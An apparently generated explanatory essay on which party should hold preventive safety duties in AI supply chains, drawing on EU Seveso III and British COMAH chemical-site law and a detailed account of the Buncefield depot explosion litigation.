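# Identifying the duty holder when AI hazards are not located at one site

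## What is a duty holder, and who takes part in making and using an AI system?

In safety law, a duty holder is a person or company required to take safety measures before any harm occurs. Examples include a factory owner who must fit guards to machines and a company that must show how it will keep its chemical plant from exploding. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) uses the term for whoever creates a risk and is therefore legally responsible for managing it. Some regulators apply the term more broadly. WorkSafe Tasmania's *Duty holder* includes designers, manufacturers, importers, suppliers and individual workers.

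The duty holder at a chemical plant is usually easy to identify because one company, which European law calls the operator, runs the plant. An artificial intelligence (AI) system seldom has one such company. For example, one firm trains the model, another rents out the computers, and a third may adapt the model for hospitals. The hospital that uses it may be in a different country from all of them. Each could take only some of the precautions against harm, so lawmakers have to decide which of them must act, and on which risks.

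### Duty, liability and blame

A company can break a preventive duty without hurting anyone. Under the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, the main British safety statute, a risk of harm is enough for an offence, according to HSE's *Health and safety law (criminal law)*. *The Development of Safety Legislation* (1996), by the Scottish judge Lord Cullen, describes a prosecution of London's Science Museum in which the prosecutors only had to prove that the bacterium that causes legionnaires' disease might escape from the museum's cooling tower.

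Liability to compensate an injured person is a separate matter. Under section 47 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974*, a breach of the Act's general duties gives a victim no right to sue, though the victim keeps any right under other law, such as the law of negligence.

The House of Lords had to separate these ideas in a case about a 1990 fire at Associated Octel's chemical plant in Ellesmere Port. According to The Independent's *Law Report* (1996), a contractor's employee was cleaning a tank with acetone, which he kept in an old paint bucket, when his light bulb broke and lit the vapour. The fire burned him badly. Octel argued that it had no right to control how an independent contractor did its work. Lord Hoffmann replied that Octel was confusing an employer's liability for somebody else's wrongdoing with a duty that falls on the employer itself. Repairing the tank was part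 of running the plant, so Octel had to insist on whatever reasonably practicable conditions the job needed. It had given the man a face mask but no safe lamp or closed container, and the House of Lords upheld its conviction.

Who *deserved* blame for that fire is a third question, one of moral responsibility, and the verdict did not depend on it. With AI, the question of blame may have no good answer. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026), a paper that Microsoft funded, points out that a failure can result from several firms' choices, each reasonable on its own, so that nobody is fully to blame. The paper objects to putting the whole burden on one party because this would not match where moral responsibility lies, and because that party would answer for things it can neither know about nor control. The first objection seems weak against a preventive duty,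 which did not follow blame closely in Octel's case either. The second is much more serious, since a duty holder without knowledge and control cannot carry out the duty.

A duty still applies when no one is to blame. Reed and colleagues describe how the Dutch tax authority used a scoring system that marked thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities as suspected fraudsters. The authority argued that no human had personally decided to discriminate. The Dutch data protection regulator rejected this argument because an organisation that deploys such a system takes on responsibility for deploying it.

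### Why the law names someone in advance

Courts can sort out compensation after an accident. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) notes that product liability law can hold every firm in the chain of sale liable to the victim and let the firms work out who ultimately pays. But someone has to run a safety test before an accident happens, and if the law does not say who must run it, each firm has a reason to leave it to the next.

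British law took its current approach to identifying duty holders from a committee under Lord Robens, which reported in 1972. Hansard's *Safety and Health at Work*, a record of the parliamentary debate, quotes the report as placing primary responsibility on "those who create the risks and those who work with them". The committee also treated work, rather than the workplace, as the source of risk, according to the British Safety Council's *How Robens super charged the safety system*, so the general duties apply wherever the work is done.

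Cullen explains that major hazards need someone to look ahead because big accidents tend to come from several factors coinciding, so the next one is unlikely to repeat the last. After the Flixborough explosion of 1974 and the toxic release at Seveso, Italy, in 1976, Britain required companies to identify their own hazards and demonstrate their controls to the regulator. One reason not to have the state approve everything itself is that, as an official committee warned in 1979, strongly interventionist licensing tends to move responsibility away from the operator.

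A duty holder may hire others to do the work, but it still holds the duty. In *McDermid v Nash Dredging and Reclamation Co Ltd* (1986), a civil case about an employer's duty of care, Lord Brandon explained that an employer cannot defend itself by showing that it delegated the task to someone it reasonably believed competent. Safe Work Australia's *Principles that apply to work health and safety duties* explains that, under Australia's model safety law, a contract term meant to transfer or reduce a duty is invalid.

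Several parties can also hold the same duty at once. SafeWork SA's *Primary duty of care* gives the example of a labour-hire firm and the business where its workers are placed. Both owe the workers a full duty of care, each as far as it can influence or control the matter. They may agree on who does what to avoid duplicating work, and Safe Work Australia adds that they must consult and coordinate with each other.

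### The AI supply chain, role by role

An AI model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, which a computer has adjusted by training on data. The AI supply chain consists of the firms and people who handle a model from training to use. One firm may fill several of the roles below, and the names for these roles vary. Reed and colleagues use "deployer" for a firm that adapts a model, while EU law and most other writing use it for the organisation that puts the finished system into use.

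The *compute supplier* owns the data centres and chips. It can see who rents them, how many they rent and for how long, but it does not normally inspect what customers run on them. It does not shape the model's behaviour. It can halt a training run by cutting off the customer, but it cannot halt a finished model that somebody has moved to other machines.

The *developer* trains the original model. It sees the training data, the test results and the known failings, and until release it can change nearly anything about the model or decide not to release it. It has a poor view of how the model will eventually be used. Wang and colleagues argue that many uses of a general-purpose model are hard or impossible to foresee, and that the law has long been reluctant to hold makers of general-purpose tools liable for what others do with them; telephone makers, for example, are not liable for crimes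 that people plan by phone.

A *host* runs the model on its own computers and sells access, usually through an interface (API) that sends requests to the model and returns its answers. The host and the developer are often the same company. A host can technically see every request and answer, though privacy terms may limit what it keeps or reads. It can add filters, replace the model with a corrected version, suspend a customer or switch the model off.

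A *model repository*, such as the website Hugging Face, stores model files for others to download. Its operator can see the file, its description and the number of downloads, but not what happens to the file after it is downloaded. The operator can add a warning, restrict access or delete the file from its own site.

The *fine-tuner* trains an existing model further on new data to change how it behaves. It can do this without knowing how the developer built the model, and without the developer knowing. The fine-tuner can see its own data and tests, and can correct or withdraw its own version. But after fine-tuning, it is hard to tell whose work caused a given behaviour. Wang and colleagues compare the rule for component makers, who are mostly responsible only for defects in their own part. That rule requires the part to stay distinct from the product, and nobody can cleanly separate a fine-tuned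 model into what the developer and the fine-tuner each contributed.

An *integrator* builds the model into a product, for example a program for managing patient records. The integrator decides which data the model can read and which actions it may take without a person's approval. It can test how the product behaves, narrow those permissions, or withdraw the product, but it usually leaves the model itself unchanged.

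The *deployer* uses the system in its professional work. A hospital or bank knows its own patients or customers better than its suppliers do, and it can train staff, insist that a person checks each output, or stop using the system. The deployer may still know little about the product. Reed and colleagues give three reasons: suppliers keep what they know confidential, suppliers may not have noticed the risk themselves, and some risks appear only when different firms' technologies interact.

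The last participant is the *end user*, such as a nurse, who sees one exchange at a time and can question or ignore the answer. A person who downloads a model and runs it at home is both the end user and the host, and with some skill can also be a fine-tuner.

### Hosted models and open-weight models

How a developer releases a model determines who keeps control of it. The weights of a hosted model stay on the host's computers, which process every request. The host can therefore watch for misuse, correct a fault for all its customers in one update, and withdraw the model from everybody on the same day. The host keeps this control even when a customer fine-tunes the model through the host's interface, as long as the fine-tuned model stays on the host's computers.

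An open-weight model is one whose weights the developer publishes for anyone to download, change and run. The developer cannot see how people use the model unless they report it. It can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it, and taking the file down does not remove copies already downloaded. Whoever runs a copy therefore becomes the one who can monitor, correct or withdraw it. A commercial host of an open-weight model can do these things for its own customers, but a customer it cuts off can download the same file and keep using it.

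Wang and colleagues argue that developers and other upstream firms should not escape responsibility, partly because they "retain the ability to control the systems they release". These firms do retain that ability when they host the model, but they mostly lose it once they release an open-weight model.

### Four questions for any candidate

Four questions help identify the duty holder: whether a party controls the hazard, whether it knows enough about it, whether it can afford the measures, and whether a regulator can reach it. These overlap with the criteria that Reed and colleagues propose: contribution, knowledge, control and preventive capacity. Contribution rules out few candidates, since nearly everyone in an AI supply chain contributes something. Their criteria don't include whether a regulator can reach the party, perhaps because they start from banks and online platforms that regulators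 already supervise.

Control means being able to change what the system does, or stop it. Control can be indirect. Octel could have controlled the tank job by setting conditions for its contractor. Indirect control of this kind depends on bargaining power. Brown (2023), in *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains*, warns that small firms selling AI services may lack the power, access or capability to deal with every risk, and Wang and colleagues describe a handful of upstream companies with immense market power. A clinic cannot set conditions for those companies as Octel could for a tank repairer.

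Knowledge has to include what a party could find out with reasonable effort. Otherwise the law rewards firms for not looking. Reed and colleagues note that it already does so to some extent, because a company that monitors closely creates evidence that can be used against it. One party can also pass knowledge to another. British courts have held that an employer may have to give safety information to another company's workers, and Brown wants channels for businesses using AI to report faults to the supplier best placed to fix them.

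A duty holder needs money mainly for precautions, and much less for compensation. Most British safety duties require only what is "reasonably practicable", and the duty holder must prove that it could not reasonably have done more. A few duties are strict. Cullen cites a 1949 case in which an employer was in breach because a hoist failed, although nobody could have predicted or explained the failure. If a strict duty falls on a firm that cannot pay for the precaution, the firm will probably fail to take it and be prosecuted.

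A regulator can reach a duty holder only if it knows the duty holder's name and address and can impose an effective penalty. Models cross borders easily, as Wang and colleagues observe, but inspectors cannot readily follow them.

An invented case shows how the answers can differ. A developer abroad publishes an open-weight model. Four people in Leeds fine-tune it on patient records to suggest drug doses, a large cloud company near London hosts their version, and a hospital in Manchester uses it. The original model tends to fill in missing numbers with plausible ones, and nearly all the records used for fine-tuning came from adults. Hospital staff sometimes leave a child's weight blank, and the system then suggests an adult dose.

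| Party | Control | Knowledge | Money | Reach for a British regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | None over this copy | Knows that the model invents numbers; has never heard of the hospital | Ample | Poor |
| Fine-tuner | Can retrain the model | Knows that the records came from adults | Too little for a trial with children | Good |
| Host | Can switch it off in minutes | Sees the traffic; cannot judge a dose | Ample | Good |
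| Hospital | Can have a pharmacist check each dose, or stop using it | Knows its patients and its blank forms | Enough for checks, not for retraining | Good |

A regulator that wanted to stop the system fastest would choose the host, but the host has no idea that anything is wrong. The fine-tuner could repair the fault but could not pay for the trial that would reveal it. A regulator might choose the hospital because it is easy to find and can catch a bad dose at the bedside, but the hospital cannot inspect or repair the defect. If the developer had kept the weights and hosted the model itself, one company would have both the control and the money, though it would still be foreign. The choice also depends on the hazard. If the worry were that the original model could help someone grow a dangerous virus, the hospital and the firm in Leeds would be almost irrelevant, and the most useful precautions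 would be the ones the developer took before publishing the model.

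## How does chemical-site law decide who the operator is?

European law on major chemical hazards puts almost all of its duties on one party, the operator of a site. The current version is *Directive 2012/18/EU* (2012), known as Seveso III after the 1976 accident. It covers sites that hold dangerous substances above set quantities, such as chemical works and fuel depots. The EU had 11,059 of these sites in 2022, about a third of them in Germany, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025).

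### The wording of the test

Under Article 3(9) of the directive, an operator is any person or company that "operates or controls an establishment or installation". An establishment is the whole location, and an installation is a technical unit within it, such as a storage tank with its pipes and pumps. Member states may add a decisive-power test, which also counts as an operator anyone who has been delegated "decisive economic or decision-making power" over the technical functioning of the site. The definition does not mention who owns the land or the equipment.

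The Council of the European Union's earlier *Council Directive 96/82/EC* (1996) used narrower wording. It defined an operator as someone who "operates or holds" a site, and its optional test covered only "decisive economic power in the technical operation thereof". A company can hold a site as its owner or tenant while someone else runs it, so replacing "holds" with "controls" moved the definition closer to whoever runs the plant.

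Adding decision-making power to the definition matters when one company pays and another decides. Economic power over technical matters is mostly the power to approve or refuse spending, for instance on a second alarm. Decision-making power is the authority to stop a pump or rewrite a procedure. Usually the same managers have both. But suppose a plant's owner pays for everything and hires a management company, for a fixed fee, to decide how the plant runs. Under the 1996 wording, the management company could argue that it fell outside the optional test, although a regulator might still have said that it "operates" the site. Under the 2012 wording, either kind of power meets that test. However, two companies will more often fit the definition at once, and it has no rule for choosing between them.

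### What an operator has to do and prove

Article 5 requires the operator to take "all necessary measures" to prevent major accidents and limit their consequences. The operator must also be able to prove to the authorities, at any time, that it has done so, so an inspector who doubts a safeguard can ask the operator to show that it is adequate.

Much of the evidence of who operates a site is in documents the operator must produce. Before a new site starts up, the operator must send the authority a notification with its name and address, the person in charge, the substances and their quantities, and anything nearby that could cause an accident or make one worse. It must report changes to these names and addresses in advance, so the authority should know before a site passes to a new operator. The operator must also write a major-accident prevention policy that sets out its aims and its managers'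 responsibilities, and review it at least every five years.

Sites with larger quantities of dangerous substances, called upper-tier establishments, also need a safety report. The operator must use it to identify possible major accidents and show that it has taken the necessary measures against them. Outside firms can help write the report, but the report must name them.

Identifying the operator gives the regulator a named company to visit. The European Commission found that in 2019–2022 inspectors visited 65% of upper-tier sites at least once a year, while the rest had a timetable based on an assessment of their hazards. Inspectors visited 86% of the smaller, lower-tier sites at least once every three years.

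### Where one establishment ends and another begins

The definitions of operator and establishment depend on each other. An establishment is the whole location "under the control of an operator", and an operator is whoever operates or controls an establishment. A regulator can avoid this circularity by starting with the physical plant. It can find the tanks and reactors that contain dangerous substances, ask who runs them, and draw the boundary around everything at that location that the same company controls.

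Who counts as the operator can change how strict the law is. Suppose a depot holds 30,000 tonnes of petrol. That is above the 25,000-tonne upper-tier threshold for petrol, so a single operator would have an upper-tier establishment and owe a safety report. If two unrelated companies each controlled half of the tanks, the same petrol would be split between two lower-tier establishments, and neither company would owe a safety report.

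Chemical parks raise this problem on a larger scale. Many German parks were once a single company's works. The old Hoechst works in Frankfurt, for instance, now houses many separate firms, and a park company supplies shared services. Each firm that controls its own plant is the operator of its own establishment. The park company is also an operator if it runs something hazardous enough, such as a large chemical store. No firm is the operator of the whole park merely because the plants stand inside one fence.

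Article 9, on "domino effects", covers the risk that an accident at one establishment sets off another at a neighbouring one. The authority must identify groups of sites whose closeness could make an accident more likely or more serious. The operators in each group must then exchange enough information for each to take account of the overall hazard in its prevention policy, safety report and emergency plans. They must also cooperate in informing the public and any neighbouring sites that the directive does not cover. The 1996 directive only required member states to ensure that suitable information was exchanged, without specifying by whom, whereas the newer one assigns this duty to the operators. It still does not make any operator responsible for a neighbour's plant, and an operator cannot make a neighbour act on the information it shares.

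### The British and German versions

Britain implements Seveso law through the Control of Major Accident Hazards (COMAH) Regulations. The 1999 version defined the operator as the person "in control of the operation of the establishment", and the 2015 version keeps control of the operation as the test. This short definition leaves regulators and courts to work out from the facts who is in control.

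Under Germany's Federal Immission Control Act, an establishment is the whole area under one operator's supervision, but the courts have long had to decide what "operator" (*Betreiber*) means. They ask who has the determining influence over how the plant is built, equipped and run, considering the legal, economic and practical circumstances together. A common summary is that the *Betreiber* runs the plant in its own name, for its own account and on its own responsibility.

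The British and German approaches will usually pick the same company, but they could differ over the fixed-fee management company described above. It controls the operation, which is the British criterion. But the plant's profits and losses belong to the owner, and a German court would count that in favour of treating the owner as *Betreiber*. The German approach makes it harder for an owner to hand its duties to a contractor with few assets, while the British approach is better for identifying the people who can intervene directly, for example by closing a valve.

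### Who ran the Buncefield depot?

Corporate groups make it harder to identify the operator. Each company in a group is a separate legal person, so a parent does not become the operator just by owning shares in a subsidiary. It can become the operator if its own managers run the site and the subsidiary exists mainly on paper. Contractors and joint ventures could also be the operator. The Buncefield fuel depot in Hemel Hempstead, north of London, had all of these arrangements. After it exploded in December 2005, the courts spent years working out who had been in charge.

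The explosion started on a part of the depot named after Hertfordshire Oil Storage Ltd (HOSL), a joint venture that the oil companies Fina and Texaco set up in 1988. By 2005, after a series of mergers, Total owned 60% of HOSL and Chevron 40%. The contracts were inconsistent about who ran the site. According to the High Court's *Colour Quest Ltd & Ors v Total Downstream UK Plc & Ors* (2009), an agreement of 1990 named HOSL as the operator, another in 1992 named Fina, and a third in 1994 named HOSL again.

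From 1991 a contractor, British Pipeline Agency (BPA), also supplied staff for the control room. They worked the controls but had to follow Fina's manuals and procedures, and the judge took the contract as evidence that Fina was running the terminal. On the neighbouring tank farm, however, the owners had engaged BPA to operate the whole site.

An emergency plan published a year before the Buncefield explosion listed four site operators at the depot, which in that respect resembled a small chemical park.

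### The night of the explosion

On the evening of 10 December 2005, petrol began to flow by pipeline into HOSL's Tank 912. The delivery was to be 8,400 cubic metres and the tank had room for 4,971, so someone in the control room had to switch the flow to another tank during the night. Shortly after three in the morning the tank's gauge stuck, and none of the three alarms that depended on it sounded.

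Another safeguard, a separate switch, should have closed the valves automatically. The COMAH Competent Authority's *Buncefield*, an investigation report by HSE and the Environment Agency, explains that this switch needed a padlock to hold its lever in the working position, but nobody had fitted one. Petrol ran out of the roof vents for more than 20 minutes, and over 250,000 litres escaped. The vapour cloud spread onto BPA's site and into nearby car parks before it ignited at 6:01. The explosion injured 43 people and killed no one, but it happened early on a Sunday, and about 16,500 people worked on the industrial estate next door.

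Some of the control lay outside the depot, with staff at a pipeline control centre in Kingsbury who set the flow of petrol into Tank 912. Eight minutes before the explosion, they raised it without warning from about 550 to about 890 cubic metres an hour, which made the overflow more than 60% faster. Seveso law excludes pipelines and pumping stations outside a site, so it put no operator's duty on the people who set the flow.

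### The civil case: Total or HOSL?

The businesses and residents who sued claimed losses of more than £750 million. Total and HOSL admitted that one of them was liable for the negligence of the supervisor on duty, but each said it was the other. The answer mattered to HOSL's shareholders because Chevron would probably have had to pay 40% of the bill if HOSL was liable.

The legal issue was vicarious liability, which makes an employer pay for harm its employee negligently causes. Total employed the supervisor but said it had lent him to HOSL. The judge, Mr Justice David Steel, applied a rule from a 1947 case about a hired crane driver. Under that rule, the test is who was entitled to tell the worker how to do his work, whether or not anyone gave him an order on the day.

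He found that the contracts leaned towards Total but did not settle the matter, so he looked at how the site worked in practice. He called HOSL "a pawn of the participants". It had never employed anyone and owned no part of the terminal, and its board met twice a year, for about two hours.

Total, by contrast, appointed the general manager without consulting HOSL's board, and an executive at its head office appraised him every year. Head office also wrote the safety manual, and the staff on site had no authority to change it. When another tank nearly overflowed in August 2003 because its gauge had stuck, the incident report went to Total's safety department, and HOSL's board did not hear of it at its next recorded meeting. Total withdrew three senior witnesses around the start of the trial, and the judge held this against the company. One of the three had answered "It's Total" when asked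 during Total's own investigation whether the operator was HOSL or Total.

The High Court therefore held Total liable for the supervisor's negligence. It also found, according to Process Engineering's *Total facing £750m damages bill following Buncefield ruling*, that head office staff had failed to issue an adequate system for preventing overfilling, and that the control room had no written procedure for filling tanks even after the near miss. The Court of Appeal's judgment in *Shell UK Ltd & Ors v Total UK Ltd & Ors* (2010) left Total responsible for meeting the claims.

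Britain did not use Seveso's decisive-power test here, but the evidence shows why the 2012 change in the test's wording could matter. The general manager went to HOSL's board for budgets and resources, and to Total for instructions on running the site. A test of economic power alone might well have pointed to the board, which could do nothing unless Total's and Chevron's directors agreed. A test of decision-making power points fairly clearly to Total.

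### What the regulator had on file

The official records were inconsistent about who the operator was. In January 2000, the general manager submitted the COMAH notification on Total's notepaper and named Total as the operator. Three years later, HSE named HOSL as the operator in a letter to the county council. Then, in July 2003, a Total engineer submitted a safety report that he had written almost alone, and HOSL's directors did not receive a copy.

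The safety report arrived despite the confusion over names, but its contents were a more serious problem. It identified a fire at Tank 912 as a major accident scenario and stated that every critical task at the terminal had a proper procedure. Yet Total accepted at trial that nobody had carried out the risk analysis its own system required for filling tanks, so the procedure did not exist. The enormous document produced to meet the duty to prove safety therefore contained a false statement about the operation that later went wrong. Even if the right operator had been named, correcting that statement would have required an inspector to ask for the procedure.

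### The criminal case: five companies

The civil judge declined to decide who the operator was under COMAH. During the closing speeches, he had learned that HSE had charged HOSL, not Total, with breaking the COMAH regulations. He said that his judgment did not address whether this was legitimate.

In 2010 St Albans Crown Court sentenced five companies over the Buncefield explosion. Total and BPA had pleaded guilty, and the other three were convicted at trial. SHP's *£5.3m fine for Buncefield devastation* put the fines at £5.35 million and the costs at £4.08 million. The division between the companies comes from BBC News' *Firms ordered to pay almost £10m over Buncefield blast* and Operations Engineer's *£9.5m bill for firms behind Britain's most costly industrial disaster*.

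| Company | Part in the events | Offences | Fine and costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total UK | Ran the HOSL site day to day | Three, including failing to protect employees and the public | £6.2 million |
| HOSL | Joint venture company | Failing to prevent major accidents; pollution | £2.45 million |
| BPA | Ran the neighbouring tank farm | Two environmental offences | £780,000 |
| TAV Engineering | Designed and supplied the switch | Failing to protect workers and the public | £1,500 |
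| Motherwell Control Systems | Installed and maintained the switch | Failing to protect workers and the public | £1,500 |

A civil court had described HOSL as a pawn, yet HOSL was convicted of failing to prevent a major accident, which is the central duty of an operator. SHP described HOSL as responsible for the "overall operation" of the site and Total for day-to-day operations. That division may reconcile the two results, but it overstates the role of a board that met for four hours a year. HOSL was easy for a regulator to reach, but it had no staff of its own to carry out the duty. Its only assets were sums that its shareholders owed it, so Total and Chevron presumably paid the fine.

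Total was still convicted because British prosecutors had a second law to use. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Oil companies fined for Buncefield explosion [UK]* records that Total's guilty pleas included a charge under the Health and Safety at Work Act, whose general duties do not depend on being the operator of a major-hazard site. If COMAH had been the only law available, the outcome would have depended on correctly identifying whether Total or HOSL was the operator.

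The same general law also applied to TAV and Motherwell. Neither had any control over the depot, so neither could have been its operator under any of the definitions above. TAV knew why the switch needed its padlock but did not tell Motherwell or the people running the site. Motherwell's staff thought the padlock was there to stop tampering, and after each test they left the lever unsecured, either out of position or able to fall out of position. The COMAH Competent Authority criticised both firms. TAV knew that customers used its switches at hazardous sites, and Motherwell was experienced enough to have asked about the padlock.

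A system built around one operator is weakest where that operator depends on its suppliers' knowledge. The operator has to take all necessary measures, but Seveso law puts no matching duty on suppliers to hand over the knowledge it needs. At Buncefield, the gauge on Tank 912 had been sticking on and off since August 2005. The site's managers could have found that fault by watching their own screens, but they had not dealt with it effectively. The fault in the switch was much harder to see from the control room, and the two firms that could have explained it were held to account in law only after the explosion. By then Motherwell, one of the two, was in voluntary liquidation (Branagh, 2010, *Three firms guilty over Buncefield explosion*).

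## Where does a duty tied to one site break down for AI?

The courts took years to work out who ran the Buncefield depot, but the petrol was known to be in Tank 912 in Hemel Hempstead, and British inspectors could inspect it there. An AI model may have no fixed location, and a duty tied to one site can then miss the hazard or fall on the wrong firm.

### Five assumptions behind a site-based duty

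Seveso law depends on five assumptions about the hazard. The directive doesn't list them, but its articles would make little sense without them.

1. The hazard is in one place. The operator must give the authority the full address of its establishment, which the European Union defines as a location where dangerous substances are present.
2. One party controls that place. This is the operator, and nearly every duty falls on it.
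3. Control lasts as long as the hazard does. The operator must tell the authority in advance if it plans to close the site permanently. Once the tanks are empty, the duty can end because the danger has ended too.
4. Harm spreads outward from the site. Member states must aim to keep suitable distances between hazardous sites and homes. Around upper-tier sites, authorities plan for emergencies outside the fence, and people who could be affected receive safety instructions without having to ask.
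5. The regulator has authority over the place. Inspectors can visit, and the state must stop the use of any plant whose safety measures are seriously deficient.

Chemical sites do not always fit these assumptions. Several companies shared control at Buncefield, and toxic smoke can cross a border. If an upper-tier site could harm people in another member state, the host country must give that state enough information to plan for an accident. But smoke has to travel through the air, so both governments can work out roughly who needs a warning.

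### Hazards that Seveso law leaves to other laws

Article 2(2) of the directive excludes the transport of dangerous substances by road, rail, water or air outside the sites it covers, along with temporary storage on the way. It also excludes pipelines between sites, such as the one that fed Tank 912. A depot's operator must control the risk while a road tanker fills up inside the depot, but once the tanker leaves, transport law covers the petrol and other people owe the duties.

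The directive also excludes military sites, radiation hazards, most mining, landfill, and offshore oil and gas, so not every exclusion concerns movement. An offshore production platform, for example, may stay in one spot for decades. Offshore oil and gas has its own 2013 directive, which the Joint Research Centre's *Industrial risk* lists beside Seveso III. The relevant precedents for AI are the exclusions for transport and pipelines.

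The European Union says in the directive's recitals, which explain its purpose, that lawmakers should exclude an activity only if another law makes it equally safe. It also says the European Commission should keep looking for gaps, particularly new and emerging risks. So hazards that leave their site are a much older problem than AI, and lawmakers dealt with them by writing separate laws. A model that leaves its developer's computers would need similar laws.

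### Four AI cases

The five assumptions hold to different degrees for a model in training, a hosted model, a fine-tuned copy that has left the developer's computers, and an unmodified downloaded copy.

| Assumption | Training cluster | Hosted model | Fine-tuned copy | Downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The hazard is in one place | Partly; some clusters span several sites | No | Yes for this copy, but its faults may come from elsewhere | Yes for each copy, but there may be thousands |
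| One party controls the place | Usually, though the trainer may be a tenant | No; one firm may still control the model | Yes, though two firms shaped the model | Yes, whoever runs it |
| Control lasts as long as the hazard | Yes, until the weights leave | Yes, while the weights stay with hosts | Yes for the fine-tuner, no for the developer | Yes for the user, no for the developer |
| Harm spreads outward from the site | No | No | No | No |
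| The regulator has authority over the place | Yes, if it is in the regulator's country | Only over some of the places | Yes, if the fine-tuner is in its country | Only if it is in its country and the regulator can find it |

### A training cluster

A training cluster, a large group of linked computers that train one model, is AI's closest equivalent to a chemical works. It has an address, it uses a great deal of electricity, and an inspector could enter and order a halt.

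Shilov (2026) reports in *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* that the largest clusters are outgrowing single data centres because one site cannot supply enough power and cooling. Microsoft has linked data centres in Wisconsin and Atlanta, roughly 700 miles apart, according to GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?*. In Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, a manager describes "a network of sites" supporting a single training job.

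Seveso law could cover Microsoft's arrangement by treating the two data centres as separate establishments with the same operator. It would be harder to apply to a developer that was trying to hide. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes "compute structuring", in which a developer splits a training run between several cloud companies to keep each part below the reporting threshold, much as money launderers split up bank deposits. Dividing a petrol depot between two companies has a similar effect, but an inspector could still see the two halves side by side.

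It is unclear whether developers can train the strongest models on scattered machines that exchange little data. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* acknowledges this doubt but warns that regulators could lose the ability to detect large training runs within a decade. Microsoft's linked sites are weak evidence for that warning because they depend on a dedicated network so large that it is hard to hide. The company added 120,000 miles of fibre for it in a year, according to TechInformed.

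Control can also be split between landlord and tenant. TechInformed reports that the same network serves both OpenAI and Microsoft's own AI teams. If OpenAI trains a model there, Microsoft runs the building and the chips, while OpenAI decides what the model learns. Seveso's definition would probably make Microsoft the operator because it runs the site, although OpenAI would know far more about the hazard.

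The assumption that harm spreads outward from a site fails for AI. A thief could copy a model's weights over the internet from another continent, so keeping homes away from the building would not protect anyone from the model.

### A hosted model

A host may answer one request from a data centre in Ireland and the next from one in Virginia, and the person harmed by an answer may live in neither place. If the Irish authorities closed the data centre there, the host could send its requests elsewhere and the model might only become slower, whereas closing a refinery removes the hazard from that place.

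A firm can keep control of an AI model even when the model's link to any one place has weakened. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, explain that firms selling AI as a service write contracts that let them dictate how customers use the service, and change or withdraw it at will. These firms therefore keep control after a customer has built the model into a product.

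One model can have several hosts, though. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) records that OpenAI serves its models through Google's cloud, and that ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, has used them through a Microsoft licence. A regulator looking for whoever controls ByteDance's use of the models would have to consider both OpenAI and Microsoft.

In some networks no company controls all the machines. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes systems such as Petals and Bittensor, which can split a single request between computers in different places whose owners have no particular reason to trust each other. Many small installations might also together use as much computing power as one large data centre, though none is big enough for a regulator to notice.

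### A fine-tuned copy

If a fine-tuned model stays on the original host's computers, it is a hosted model that one more firm has shaped. But suppose a copy leaves, and the four people in Leeds from the earlier example run their drug-dose model in their own server room. The room would have one address and one controller, and a British regulator could inspect it. Apart from containing no chemicals, it would closely match Seveso's definition of an establishment.

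The duty would still work badly, because the model's tendency to make up missing numbers came from the developer abroad, and the fine-tuners may not know about it. A depot operator can look up how petrol behaves, but there is no equivalent reference book for a model's faults, so the fine-tuners would have to think of the right test themselves. If they found and fixed the fault, the repair would not reach anyone else's copy of the model.

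### A downloaded copy

A model on somebody's home computer fits Seveso's assumptions well, because it is in one place and one person controls it until they delete it. But there are too many such places to track easily. The European Commission can count the EU's Seveso sites, but no regulator has a comparable list of downloaded models.

Copying a model also differs from moving a chemical because the original stays where it was. A tanker that takes petrol from a depot leaves less petrol there, but a download creates a second copy of the hazard, which the developer cannot recall.

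Seveso law can ignore a can of petrol in a garage because small quantities cannot cause a major accident. This reasoning only partly applies to AI. One copy of a model has all of the model's capabilities, but a person with one computer can run far fewer copies at once than a company with a data centre. For mass fraud, a threshold on computing power may therefore work like Seveso's quantity thresholds, but it would not work for a harm that takes only one good answer, such as instructions for making a dangerous virus.

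### The accountability horizon

A chemical company can find out about its neighbours because they are nearby. The authority must also give the operator any information it has about the site's surroundings that the operator needs to deal with domino effects. Firms in an AI supply chain, however, are connected by contracts and flows of data, and may never learn of each other's existence.

A firm generally knows the companies it deals with directly, and perhaps the companies those partners deal with. Beyond that, it may not know who is involved or where the data goes. Cobbe, Veale and Singh call this limit the firm's "accountability horizon".

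A firm's knowledge is incomplete even about the parts of the supply chain it can see. Developers know little about how a system is used, and customers know little about how it was trained. Cobbe and colleagues therefore conclude that in many cases nobody knows enough about both training and use, or controls enough of both, to assess the risks reliably.

*Position is Power* (2025) gives an example of this problem in system prompts, the standing instructions a firm gives a model before the user types anything. Each firm in the chain can add instructions but can see only its own. A hospital might tell an assistant to keep its answers short, unaware that its software supplier had told the assistant to end every answer with a warning. The assistant might then drop the warnings, and neither firm would know why.

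The chain of firms can also change from one use to the next. Cobbe and colleagues describe a video service that detects a face and sends it to a second company's service to identify the person, which may in turn trigger an alert in a third system. Nobody can be sure beforehand which firms will take part. AI agents, which choose their own steps towards a goal, make this even harder to predict. Reed and colleagues point out that an agent can recruit other AI systems while it works, and some of these may be untrustworthy.

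Firms can see a little further along an AI supply chain than they do now. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that AI providers check who their customers are, as banks do, and that firms track data as it passes between them. But they warn that monitoring customers reveals only one or two more steps in the chain, and that laws based on risk management are arguably unsuitable for such chains.

This last conclusion seems too strong. Buncefield's managers did not know what the padlock on the depot's switch was for either, and the depot still needed a risk assessment. They lacked a supplier with a duty to tell them. A more serious difficulty is finding someone to hold the duty at all. A reviewer for Jotwell, a website about legal scholarship, notes that most proposed rules assume that some party can control the system. Cobbe and colleagues found that typically no one controls the whole chain, although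 they accept that a single organisation will sometimes be the right one to hold to account.

### Mapping the supply chain

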